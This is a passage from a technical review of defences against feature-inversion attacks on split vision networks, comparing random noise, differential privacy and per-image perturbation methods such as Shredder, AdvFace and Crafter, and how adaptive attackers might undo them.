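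A defence that computes a separate shift for each image is also deterministic if its procedure is fixed. It sends $z'=z+\delta(z)$. If $\delta$ varies more slowly than the features, so that $\|\delta(z_1)-\delta(z_2)\|\le k\|z_1-z_2\|$ for some $k<1$, two different feature vectors can't produce the same $z'$, because their shifts differ by less than the vectors do. The attacker can then recover $z$ by starting from $z'$ and repeatedly computing $z\leftarrow z'-\delta(z)$, which gets closer at every step. This argument may not cover shifts that change abruptly from one image to the next, but the attacker can still retrain.

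*Decoy* (2026) tests several transformations of time-series data separately. A secret rotation and a rescaling called whitening, both of which an attacker can reverse in principle, made no measurable difference to reconstruction. The one step that discards information, removing each vector's length, raised the normalised error from 0.73 to 1 on heartbeat recordings and from 0.44 to 1 on traffic data, where 1 is no better than guessing the mean. This fits the theory, but the increase is suspiciously large, because vectors in many dimensions all have nearly the same length and the method's own decoder restores the average length with little error. An attacker who learned to do the same might recover much of what the tested attacks missed.

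Protection against an attacker who knows the defence therefore has to come from a many-to-one map or from randomness. Sending only the sign of $x_1$ is many-to-one, as are rounding features and setting them to zero. Such a map protects the input only if realistic inputs that differ in what the owner wants to hide end up with the same $z'$. This is particularly hard to achieve for text. Fan and Wang cite a proof that language models almost surely give different activations to different prompts. Because there are finitely many prompts of a given length but activation vectors fill a continuous space, zeroing half the activations merges many possible vectors yet may still leave every prompt with its own $z'$.

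Randomness works because many different $z$ could have produced the same $z'$, and the attacker can't tell which one did. The device has to draw new noise for each frame and keep it secret. If it draws one noise vector and adds it to every frame, the noise is a constant shift, which is one-to-one. If the attacker learns the seed of the device's random number generator, they can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

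## Adding random noise and choosing its strength

The simplest defence adds random noise to every feature and relies on the server network staying accurate despite it. The device needs only a random number generator and a setting for the noise strength, which the owner can choose with queries alone.

With Gaussian noise the camera sends $z' = z + \sigma n$, where each entry of $n$ is an independent standard normal number. Laplace noise comes from a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,b$, where $b$ is the scale. Some papers report $b$ and others the standard deviation, so comparing them may require a conversion. Dropout sets each feature to zero with a fixed probability and sends the rest unchanged.

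To set the strength, the owner can proceed as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy without noise on labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Add weak noise, for instance with 1% of each feature's own standard deviation, and measure again. Run each image several times with new noise, so that a lucky draw doesn't decide the result.
3. Double the noise until the loss of accuracy exceeds the utility budget, then narrow down the strength between the last two values.
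4. Confirm the loss on a second set of images.
5. Train a decoder on pairs of images and noisy features, and look at what it reconstructs.

The first four steps only measure how much accuracy is lost by adding noise. If the pictures in step 5 are still recognisable, plain noise can't protect the features at this split, because adding more would exceed the allowed loss of accuracy.

When nothing moves in front of a fixed camera, an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the features from many frames, even if the device draws fresh noise for each frame. A minute of an empty hallway at 25 frames per second gives 1,500 noisy copies of nearly the same features, and averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 39. The device can avoid this by sending nothing, or repeating the previous $z'$, while the scene is unchanged.

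### What plain noise costs

Dong and colleagues tried all three kinds of noise on ResNet-50 with the first 35 layers on the device. Gaussian and Laplace noise gave similar trade-offs, and the amount of noise mattered much more than its type. With Laplace noise of scale 0.2, accuracy fell by about 20%, but the reconstructed images were clearly recognisable. Limiting the loss to two points would have required far less noise.

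Dropout reduced accuracy less but also gave less protection. Both effects probably occur because neighbouring features and channels contain overlapping information, so the server can do without some of them, and an attacker can estimate the missing ones from those that arrive intact.

The results look much better on easy data. In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) added Laplace noise to the features of a small classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. Noise of scale 1.0 completely destroyed the reconstructions. At 0.5 the broad shape of the digit was still visible, and at 0.1 the attacker recovered the digit almost perfectly.

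In a second experiment they added the noise during training as well, and the classifier reached 98.19% accuracy at scale 0.1, 98.00% at 0.2 and 98.24% at 0.5. Stronger noise did not consistently lower accuracy here, but the reconstructions came from different networks, which had noise added only after training. Ten digits are also easy to tell apart even when badly blurred, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a camera would be if it had to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

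Both tests predate attacks that use large image generators. Ren and colleagues ran several attacks on features from the first of ResNet-50's four stages. The defence combined Laplace noise with NoPeek, a training penalty that makes the features depend less on the input. The table gives the share of reconstructed images that a classifier labels correctly.

| Attack | Undefended | Noise and NoPeek |
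|---|---|---|
| Basic search (2015) | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Search with an untrained network as prior | 61.0% | 26.9% |
| Improved version of that search | 65.2% | 53.3% |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 64.3% | 38.3% |
| FIA-Flow, full attack | 71.3% | 62.2% |

The defence more than halves recognition under the second attack, but reduces it by only nine points under the full FIA-Flow, where PSNR falls from 30.01 to 27.70 dB. A generator trained on natural photographs can repair moderate noise as it would other kinds of damage. Ren and colleagues report neither the noise scale nor the loss of accuracy for this test, so we can't place the result on the trade-off curve.

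Few studies have measured the effect of plain noise on newer vision models. In 2026, Perera and colleagues attacked features from DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and ConvNeXt, but the defenses they tested were pruning and compression. An owner who splits one of these models would have to measure how much accuracy is lost to noise.

### Retraining the server network on noisy features

A network trained without noise often performs badly on noisy features. If the server's operator agrees, the owner can keep $f_c$ fixed and retrain $f_s$ on noisy features. Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) do this in *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*, using the combined error on clean and noisy features so that $f_s$ learns to work with both. Titcombe and colleagues also suggest retraining $f_s$ on noisy features.

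Retraining $f_s$ doesn't change what the device sends, so at a given noise strength the best attacker does exactly as well as before. But it lets the device add stronger noise for the same loss of accuracy.

How much that helps depends on whether the private information is as redundant as the information the task needs. In the earlier example, where the answer is the sign of $x_1$, suppose that 16 features each carry a copy of $x_1$ and one feature carries the private value $x_2$. A server that reads a single copy can tolerate noise of standard deviation 0.063 while losing at most two points of accuracy. After retraining, it can average all 16 copies, which cuts the noise to a quarter, so the owner can raise the standard deviation to 0.25. The attacker can average the copies too and still knows $x_1$ as precisely as before. But because $x_2$ has only one copy, the attacker's squared error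 on it rises from 0.004 to 0.06.

Retraining the on-device network $f_c$ at the same time is riskier, because training can most easily reduce the effect of the noise by making all the features larger. Accuracy then recovers, but the same noise is weaker relative to the features and protects them less. Titcombe and colleagues trained both halves together in the experiment with the 98% accuracies, so this may have contributed to the flat results. Limiting the size of the features, as differential privacy does, prevents this growth.

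### Shredder: training the noise

Shredder, a method by Mireshghallah and colleagues, uses gradients through the server network to find a pattern of noise that does little harm to accuracy, rather than adding equal noise everywhere. It leaves the weights of both halves of the model unchanged.

The owner first prepares the noise offline:

1. Create a noise tensor $n$ with one entry per feature, and fill it with draws from a Laplace distribution centred on zero.
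2. Add $n$ to the features of a batch of training images, run $f_s$, and compute the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\sum_i |n_i|$$

3. Adjust only $n$ to reduce this loss. The first term keeps the answers right. The second rewards larger noise, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.
4. Check the accuracy on held-out images from time to time. When it meets the target, fit a Laplace distribution to the entries of $n$.
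5. If the fit is good, save the parameters of the distribution and the rank order of the entries, from the largest to the smallest, and discard $n$ itself.
6. Repeat until there are 20 saved distributions, each with its own order.

For each new image, the device picks one of the 20 distributions at random, draws one number from it for each feature, and arranges the numbers in the saved order. It then adds them to the features and sends the result.

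Mireshghallah and colleagues split the model at the last convolutional layer and estimated the mutual information between the input and the features with and without this noise.

| Network | Accuracy loss (points) | Information before (bits) | Information after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 1.34 | 301.84 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1.42 | 236.34 | 90.2 |
| SVHN network (house numbers) | 1.12 | 19.2 | 7.1 |
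| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 1.95 | 12,661.51 | 4,439.0 |
| VGG-16 (faces) | 1.68 | 28,732.21 | 7,268.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 1.99 | 27.8 | 7.8 |

The reported average accuracy loss is 1.58%. The reported average reduction in mutual information is 74.70%, but the reductions listed for the six networks average about 72%.

A large percentage reduction in mutual information can still leave a lot of information for reconstructing the input. The 4,439 bits that remain for AlexNet are about 555 bytes, roughly the size of a heavily compressed thumbnail, and 20 bits are enough to single out one person among a million. The total also doesn't show what the remaining bits describe, since mutual information counts every bit equally. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure guarantees nothing to an individual user, and they ran no reconstruction attack. The estimates are also doubtful,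 since tens of thousands of test images are far too few to measure thousands of bits reliably.

The saved order is a more serious weakness because it removes most of the randomness. It preserves accuracy by putting the large noise values where they do little harm to the server's predictions. But when the device draws thousands of numbers from one distribution and sorts them, the sorted list is almost the same every time. AlexNet sends 9,216 features at this split, and with that many draws, fixing the order leaves only about a thousandth of the noise variance random, so the device is in effect adding one of 20 nearly constant shifts.

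An attacker who has the saved patterns can subtract each one in turn and keep the result that looks most like real features. The device's choice among the 20 patterns adds at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty. An attacker without the patterns could train a decoder on defended features, and the decoder could learn the patterns from them. Drawing each noise value independently, with its own learned scale, would avoid this problem.

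### Fitting the noise to the input

The follow-up to Shredder, called Cloak, does use a separate scale for each value. *Not All Features Are Equal* (2020) presents it as a way to find the parts of the input that the task doesn't need and suppress them before anything leaves the device. Cloak works on the image itself:

$$x' = (x + v)\cdot b + \mu,\qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Training makes each entry of $\sigma$ as large as possible while keeping the task accurate, so a large $\sigma_i$ means that pixel $i$ can be very noisy without much loss of accuracy. The mask $b$ removes pixels entirely, and $\mu$ replaces them with a constant. A split network can use the same idea, because features computed from $x'$ can't reveal more about $x$ than $x'$ does.

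Cloak has one set of noise levels for all images. For detecting smiles, it has to preserve every place where a mouth might appear. In *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021) replace the fixed levels with a small network that looks at each image and chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel value:

$$x'_i = w_i x_i + (1-w_i)\,v_i,\qquad v_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

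A weight of 1 sends the value unchanged, and a weight of 0 sends pure noise. They train this network together with the classifier, and minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\sum_i \ln(1-w_i)$$

The second term grows without limit as a weight approaches 1, so the network keeps a pixel value only if it helps the task enough. On photographs of faces, the trained network kept the area around the mouth in the green channel and replaced almost everything else with noise. Choosing the weights for these photographs takes less than 0.5% as much computation as the classifier.

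Kariyappa and colleagues tested privacy by training a second classifier on the noisy images, as an adaptive attacker would, to recover something the task didn't require. In one test, the task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the attacker tried to identify the digit itself. At 98% accuracy on the task, the attacker named the right digit 97.8% of the time under Cloak and 48% under adaptive noise. That is a large improvement, but adaptive noise still leaks a good deal, because anyone who knows only whether the digit is below 5 can guess it correctly about 20% of the time.

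This test measures how well the method hides one attribute. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't try to reconstruct the images. They also retrained the server's classifier for both methods, so an owner who can't change the server should expect to lose more accuracy.

### Differential privacy for features

The methods so far set the noise by its effect on accuracy. Differential privacy sets it by a guarantee. A device that adds noise satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ local differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

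$$\Pr[z'\in S\mid x_1]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[z'\in S\mid x_2]+\delta$$

The two inputs must produce similar distributions of features, so that $z'$ gives little evidence about which one the camera captured. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. "Local" means that the device adds the noise before sending, so the owner doesn't have to trust the server.

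The device first clips the features, which means that it shrinks any vector longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$:

$$z \leftarrow z\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|z\|}\right)$$

Without clipping, one unusual image could produce features far from all the others, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, any two feature vectors are at most $2C$ apart. This largest possible distance is called the sensitivity, $\Delta$. Gaussian noise then needs a standard deviation of

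$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The usual proof of this formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about $9.7C$. With this much noise, a server using the best possible rule to tell apart two images whose clipped features were as different as possible would be right 54% of the time. Strong privacy for every pair of inputs necessarily conflicts with useful answers, because it makes even images with different right answers almost indistinguishable to the server.

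Published tests therefore use a much larger $\varepsilon$ or protect less than the whole image. In *Collaborative Inference over Wireless Channels with Feature Differential Privacy*, Seif, Nie and colleagues (2024) had 12 cameras photograph one object from different angles and a server classify it from their averaged features. Accuracy was 50.5% at an $\varepsilon$ of about 4, 73.9% at 6.3 and 82.8% at 10. Their definition of privacy covers whether one camera's features were included, which is a weaker guarantee than hiding which image the camera saw. They did not test an inversion attack. Titcombe and colleagues cite a test on heart recordings in which accuracy fell from 98.9% to roughly 90% at $\varepsilon = 10$.

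Ryu and colleagues clipped each feature to a bound $B$ and added Laplace noise of scale $2B/\varepsilon$. They then tried to invert the noisy features with the search attack of He and colleagues, using the weights of $f_c$. At $\varepsilon = 200$, where the noise scale is a hundredth of the bound, they judged that the reconstructed images revealed nothing meaningful. The table shows the accuracy without and with this noise, after retraining the server network.

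| Dataset | Split after layer 1 | Split after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.5% to 93.1% | 93.0% to 92.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 92.7% to 91.1% | 92.9% to 88.5% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 69.6% to 66.0% | 67.3% to 62.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 82.9% to 75.9% | 84.5% to 69.8% |

Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise lowers accuracy more when the images within a class vary more, as photographs of birds do compared with pictures of the same traffic sign. But in their CIFAR-10 experiments with the later split, accuracy is still about 13 points below the original when $\varepsilon$ is raised to 5,000, which makes the noise 25 times weaker and the images visible again. Clipping or the retraining procedure therefore probably causes most of the 15-point loss, and a better procedure might reduce it.

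The protection is also likely to be weaker than it looks. The search matches the noisy features and separates the picture from the noise only by favoring smooth images. A decoder trained on noisy features, or a search with a modern image generator, would probably recover more. PSNR did not help in judging the results, because it stayed almost flat until $\varepsilon$ exceeded 1,000, although some images became visible at 500.

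### What ε promises

Suppose an attacker considers two images equally likely before seeing the features. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the features can raise the odds in favour of one of them to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. This limit is 1.1 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 200$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ has 87 digits, so the guarantee provides no practical protection. The poor reconstructions that Ryu and colleagues saw at $\varepsilon = 200$ therefore came from the noise's effect on one attack, not from the guarantee.

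Their $\varepsilon$ also covers only a single feature. Noise of scale $2B/\varepsilon$ is enough to hide a change in one feature, but two images can differ in all of them, so the guarantee for a whole image is $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the number of features. After the third layer there are 65,536 features, so an $\varepsilon$ of 200 becomes about 13 million.

A correctly computed $\varepsilon$ limits how much $z'$ adds to an attacker's knowledge, whatever the attacker knew before, but it doesn't measure how closely a reconstruction resembles the original image. An attacker who knows that the camera photographs faces at a door can draw an average face without looking at the features, and it will resemble every visitor to some extent. A large $\varepsilon$ gives only a weak guarantee, but the features may still be hard to invert, because the noise formula is based on the two most distinguishable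 inputs, while a reconstruction depends on how ordinary images differ.

The guarantee also weakens with every frame. If the camera sends several noisy versions of the same scene, their values of $\varepsilon$ add up in the worst case. For the 1,500 frames of the empty hallway, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, the total $\varepsilon$ would be 150.

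## Computing a separate perturbation for each image

Random noise changes all the features, whether or not a decoder relies on them. A data owner can instead compute, for each image, a small change to the features that damages the reconstruction as much as possible. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a neural network makes a mistake. Here, the owner alters the features so that the attacker's decoder makes a mistake.

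### Gradient ascent on a shadow model

The owner rarely knows the attacker's decoder, so they first train a shadow model $S$ on public images and their features, just as an attacker would. For a new image $x$ with features $z=f_c(x)$, they then look for the shift $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|S(z+\delta)-x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\mu\ \text{for every feature } i$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The owner has the weights of $S$ and can therefore compute how each feature affects the error. The usual method is projected gradient ascent:

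1. Fill $\delta$ with very small random numbers.
2. Run $S$ on $z+\delta$, and compute the gradient $g$ of the reconstruction error with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
4. Project $\delta$ back into the allowed set, by cutting any entry above $\mu$ to $\mu$ and raising any entry below $-\mu$ to $-\mu$.
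5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, or until the error stops rising, and send $z+\delta$.

The step size $\alpha$ has to suit the bound $\mu$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.02$, a feature's shift can reach the bound in ten steps, so a run of 20 steps leaves ten for corrections. If the owner has a copy of the server network $f_s$, they can run it on $z+\delta$ after every step and keep the last $\delta$ that left the predicted label unchanged.

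This can raise the reconstruction error much more than random noise of the same size. Near $z$ the decoder is roughly linear, so a shift changes the error by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If the owner gives each $\delta_i$ the same sign as $g_i$, all the terms are positive and the change is $\mu\sum_i|g_i|$. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the change is typically about $\mu\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. The split ResNet-18 sends 8,192 features. If they all had equal influence, matching the signs would change the error about 90 times as much as random signs would. Real features have unequal influence, which makes the gain smaller.

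The server's answer and the decoder's reconstructed image depend on the features in different ways. A perturbation that the owner chooses to disrupt the decoder may therefore reduce accuracy only about as much as random noise would.

### AdvFace: protecting a stored database

AdvFace, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to face recognition. It starts from the problem

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|R(z+\delta)-x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p<\xi$$

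where $R$ is the attacker's decoder and $\xi$ limits the size of the shift under some chosen norm. Since the defender doesn't know $R$, a shadow model $S$ takes its place. Wang and colleagues argue that decoders trained on pairs from the same on-device network learn similar mappings, so a shift that misleads one of them should mislead the others.

AdvFace assumes a trusted server. The device sends undefended features to the server, which computes the perturbation and stores only the perturbed version, so AdvFace as published does not protect a data owner from the server itself. The attacker is an outsider who steals the database and can also query $f_c$, for instance by buying a client device.

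The server never receives the image $x$, so it can't measure how far a reconstruction is from $x$. Instead, it decodes the features $z$ into a shadow image, $\tilde{x}=S(z)$, and runs that through the on-device network to get shadow features, $\tilde{z}=f_c(\tilde{x})$. It then chooses $\delta$ to increase the error $\|S(\tilde{z}+\delta)-\tilde{x}\|_1$ and stores $\tilde{z}+\delta$. The shadow image closely resembles the real one, so a perturbation that hides the shadow image should also hide the real image.

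The search starts at $\delta=0$, where $S(z+\delta)$ and $S(z)$ are identical, so the seemingly simpler comparison between them would give no gradient to follow. The second pass through $f_c$ and $S$ produces a slightly different image, which gives the search an initial direction.

Wang and colleagues tested AdvFace on the face-recognition network FaceNet, with the first three convolutional layers on the device and photographs of 160 by 160 pixels. They computed each perturbation in 40 steps of size 0.2, with a noise bound of 0.2. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives the results on 6,000 pairs from LFW, a standard set of face photographs. "Replay" is the share of reconstructed faces that the recognition system accepted as the real person.

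| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.13% | 0.93 | 27.87 | 97.40% |
| Random steps | 97.20% | 0.90 | 22.81 | 94.73% |
| Laplace noise | 96.27% | 0.90 | 23.12 | 93.97% |
| AdvFace | 96.43% | 0.28 | 6.97 | 4.03% |

Laplace noise is the most informative comparison because it reduces accuracy by almost the same amount as AdvFace. Laplace noise lowered accuracy by 1.86 points and barely affected the reconstruction, while AdvFace lowered it by 1.70 points and made the reconstructed faces hard to recognise.

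The row for random steps is harder to interpret. That defence lost only 0.93 points, so the owner could have made it stronger. The perturbations may also have differed in size, because the published update rule limits each of the 40 steps but not their total, and the random defence has the same limit per step. Forty steps in one direction can move a feature by 8, whereas 40 uniformly random steps mostly cancel and leave a standard deviation of about 0.7.

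AdvFace lowered accuracy by 2.57 points on CFP-FP and 2.47 points on AgeDB-30, the two other test sets, and both losses would exceed a two-point limit. Retraining the server network on perturbed features reduced the losses on the three sets to 0.35, 1.12 and 1.22 points.

The protection also worked when the attacker's decoder had a different design from the shadow model. Wang and colleagues tried three designs, one based on a U-Net, one on a ResNet and one that mirrors the layers of $f_c$, each as both the attacker and the shadow model. SSIM stayed between 0.16 and 0.29 in all nine combinations on all three test sets. The attacker's decoders and the shadow models were trained on different collections of faces, so the shadow model doesn't need the attacker's training images either.

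### The missing test of AdvFace

All of these decoders were trained on undefended features, and the size of their errors suggests that they misread the perturbed ones. Under AdvFace, the mean squared error was 0.261 on CFP-FP and 0.269 on AgeDB-30, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who ignored the features and guessed a plain mid-grey image would have done better, with an error of at most 0.25, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle. The decoder that misread the flipped signs failed in the same way.

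On LFW, the retrained server network recovered 1.35 of the 1.70 points lost with AdvFace, so a network can learn to work with the perturbed features, and presumably a decoder could too. AdvFace also uses no random numbers once the shadow model is fixed, and an attacker can often undo a fixed change (see the section on optimisation). The main experiments don't include a decoder trained on protected features, so the low SSIM scores are weak evidence of protection against an adaptive attacker.

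In the original setting, the client device outputs undefended features, so such an attacker would have to either enrol their own photographs before stealing the database, or train a shadow model and imitate the server's procedure.

Moving AdvFace to the device would protect the owner from the server and simplify the method. The device has the real image, so it can start from $z$ and $x$ and skip the shadow image. But anyone who buys the device could then feed it photographs and collect as many pairs of images and protected features as they like, which would make retraining much easier.

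### Crafter: steering reconstructions towards strangers

*Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the server is untrusted and computes the perturbation on the user's side. It aims to hide who is in a photograph while still letting the server recognise attributes such as hair colour. AdvFace pushes the reconstruction away from the original in any direction that increases the error, whereas Crafter pulls it towards an average face, one that an image generator produces from random numbers and that belongs to nobody in particular.

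The defence simulates a white-box attacker. A generator $G$, trained on public photographs, turns a list of numbers $u$ into a face. The attacker runs the search attack over $u$ instead of over pixels:

$$u^*(z')=\arg\min_u\;\|z'-f_c(G(u))\|$$

The reconstruction is then $G(u^*(z'))$. For a batch of images, Crafter chooses the features $z'$ that minimise

$$\mathrm{EMD}\bigl(G(u^*(z')),\,G(u_r)\bigr)+\beta\,\|z'-z\|$$

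where $u_r$ is random. EMD is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to move one collection of points, on average, to make it match another. If it is small, the reconstructed faces as a group look like a random group of strangers.

The second term is meant to preserve accuracy. It requires no access to $f_s$, which helps when the server's task is unknown, but like a norm bound, it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. The owner has to tune $\beta$ for each application. Wang, Ji and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 10 on one dataset and from 3.5 to 7 on another.

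The search begins with $z'=z$ and repeats four steps:

1. Run the simulated attack on the current $z'$ to find $u^*$ for every image in the batch.
2. Train a small network, called a discriminator, for several rounds to tell the reconstructed faces from average ones. Its scores give an estimate of the earth mover's distance.
3. Compute how a change in $z'$ would alter the discriminator's scores.
4. Adjust $z'$ to make the reconstructions look more average, while the penalty keeps it near $z$.

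The third step is the difficult one, because $u^*$ is itself the result of a search. Differentiating through hundreds of search steps would be slow. Crafter uses the implicit function theorem instead. Let $L$ be the attacker's matching error. At the best $u$, the gradient $\partial L/\partial u$ is zero. If $z'$ changes by $dz'$, then $u^*$ has to change by just enough to keep that gradient at zero:

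$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u^2}\,du^*+\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u\,\partial z'}\,dz'=0$$

Solving for $du^*$ gives

$$\frac{du^*}{dz'}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u\,\partial z'}$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each entry of $u$, so it is 500 × 500 in one experiment and 3,000 × 3,000 in another. Crafter approximates the matrix's inverse with a series of 150 terms.

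Wang, Ji and colleagues also tried avoiding this calculation by searching over $u$ directly and sending $f_c(G(u))$, the true features of a generated face. This preserved performance on the task less well. The better results therefore come from features that are close to the real ones but don't exactly match those of any face the generator can produce.

### What Crafter achieved

Wang, Ji and colleagues experimented on three sets of face photographs. The server predicted 40 attributes for CelebA, ten attributes for LFW, and five classes of hair colour for VGGFace2. They measured utility by AUC, the probability that the server gives a higher score to a random face with an attribute than to one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. To measure privacy, they ran a recognition network on each reconstruction and counted how often it identified the person correctly.

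On CelebA with $\beta=1$, the white-box attack identified 49.22% of people from undefended features and 8.59% from Crafter's, while the AUC fell by 0.05. In a second scenario, where the service trained a new classifier on the crafted features, identification fell from 43% to 10% and the AUC by 0.02. An owner can't compare these falls in AUC directly with a budget of two points of accuracy, because the AUC and the predicted labels can each change without the other.

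Besides the search with a generator, Wang, Ji and colleagues trained a black-box decoder and ran a hybrid attack that starts from the decoder's picture and refines it with the weights of $f_c$. On undefended LFW features, the generator search identified 82% of people, the decoder 93% and the hybrid attack 98%. In a separate test, 35 people tried to match reconstructed LFW faces to photographs. They were right in 91 of 350 answers (26%), compared with 20% for guessing, so the pictures may still have helped them a little.

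### Why Crafter might withstand an attacker who adapts

Many earlier defences train an encoder and a decoder against each other, much as Huang and colleagues did. After training, the owner deploys the encoder and can't easily change it, but an attacker can keep training the decoder. The decoder may not have been close to the best possible one when the original training ended.

Wang, Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on Disco, a defence that trains a network to remove revealing channels from the features. Disco reduced identification on LFW to zero against the original decoder. After the attacker trained the decoder further on protected features, the rate rose to between 47% and 63%, depending on Disco's settings.

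Crafter's designers expected it to withstand attackers who retrain on protected features. If each reconstruction is a random stranger, the attacker is learning to link strangers' faces to unrelated people, which should only make the attack worse. As predicted, after 70 more epochs of training on protected features, the black-box decoder identified about as many people as before, or fewer. Switching to other generators changed the identification rate by at most three points, and an attack with StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, identified nobody on CelebA.

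The tests are encouraging, but the argument behind them is incomplete. The earth mover's distance compares groups of faces, so it can be zero even when each reconstruction depends entirely on the person. Suppose a defence always turned Anna into one particular stranger and Ben into another. The strangers would look ordinary as a group, yet an attacker who learned the pairing could identify everyone.

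An attacker can also ignore the misleading picture and apply a decoder to $z'$ itself, which the penalty keeps close to the original features. Some of the tests on CelebA show that $z'$ still contains a good deal of information about identity. The figures are the share of people identified, and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller perturbation.

| Attack on Crafter's features | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
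|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a generator | 5.98% | 8.59% | 13.02% |
| Same, after training on 10% of each person's photographs | 6.77% | 10.93% | 13.28% |
| Classifier trained on named, undefended features | 9.38% | 17.97% | 21.09% |
| Average of five versions of the same batch | 10.16% | 20.31% | 26.56% |
| Same average, with each batch shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0.52% |

The classifier in the third row identifies people without reconstructing their images. It was trained on undefended features labeled with people's names, then tested on protected features of the same people. At $\beta=1$, it identified twice as many people as the search did. The threat model rules out an attacker who has such labeled features, but a company's door camera might well provide them.

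Averaging works because Crafter compares the reconstructions with a new random group of strangers each time, so repeated runs on one image produce different shifts that partly cancel. In response, Wang, Ji and colleagues shuffle the images in every batch, so that an attacker who averages the first item of each batch mixes up different people. This defense looks fragile because crafted features stay near the originals, so an attacker could probably undo the shuffling by pairing the most similar vectors. Storing the first protected version and sending it again is safer, and Crafter already does this when a batch has only a few images.

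Crafter is also slow. With features of the sizes tested on LFW, it took between 27 and 54 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Approximating the inverse matrix took 71.5% of the computation. The delay might be acceptable for someone who uploads a few photographs overnight, but it rules out live video on a small device, because a camera that records 25 frames per second would capture at least 679 more frames while Crafter processed one.

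### Perturbing the classifier's output

Two related defences protect the list of class probabilities that a classifier returns, because an attacker can also train a decoder on them. As in *ADS-C*, the classifier's owner already has the answer when choosing the perturbation, so the answer is easy to preserve.

Wen, Yiu and Hui, in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples*, follow the gradient of a shadow model for ten steps under a limit on total distortion. They change the raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities, so the result is always a valid list of probabilities. After each step, if another class scores higher than the originally predicted one, they raise the original class's score to match the highest. This keeps the predicted label, and therefore the accuracy, the same.

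On the face dataset FaceScrub, accuracy stayed at 81.52%, and the error of an ordinary decoder rose from 0.0126 to 0.2453. An attacker who knew the defence and trained a decoder to withstand it reduced the error to 0.0271, which undid about 94% of the increase and made the reconstructed faces realistic again. When Wen and colleagues trained their own shadow model in the same way, the error rose to 0.1657, but an attacker could then retrain again.

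Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, assume that the attacker will train a decoder on the protected outputs, and they choose perturbations to spoil that training. Training a new decoder after every adjustment to measure how badly it inverts private images would take too much computation, so they use a trained shadow model and compute two gradients of its weights. One is the direction in which the weights should change to make private images harder to reconstruct, and the other is the direction in which training on the perturbed outputs would change them. They then adjust the perturbations until the two directions are similar.

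This method's tiny perturbations left accuracy on FaceScrub at 94.82% and reduced the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the right person from 32.32% to 5.08%. The protection depended heavily on the attacker's choice of network. The share was 20.46% when the attacker's decoder had six blocks of layers and the shadow model had five. On handwritten digits, an attack with a diffusion model produced the right digit in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 73% to 83% without the defence.

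Another difficulty with using such poisoning for features is that many on-device networks are public, so an attacker can compute clean features for their own images and train a decoder on the pairs. Because the perturbations are so small, this decoder might invert the protected features quite well.

### Choosing between a computed shift and random noise

For the same loss of accuracy, a computed shift can protect features far better than random noise against a decoder trained on undefended features. This could make the method useful for protecting a database from a thief who is unlikely to learn about the defence. It is a weaker reason to use the method against the server, which continually receives protected features and may be able to query a device of the same model.

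An attacker with such a device could collect enough pairs to train FIA-Flow, the attack of Ren and colleagues, on protected features. FIA-Flow uses a pretrained image generator, so it differs greatly from the small convolutional decoders that AdvFace used as shadow models. AdvFace and Crafter both predate FIA-Flow, so an owner who wants to rely on either should at least include a decoder with a pretrained generator among the shadow models.

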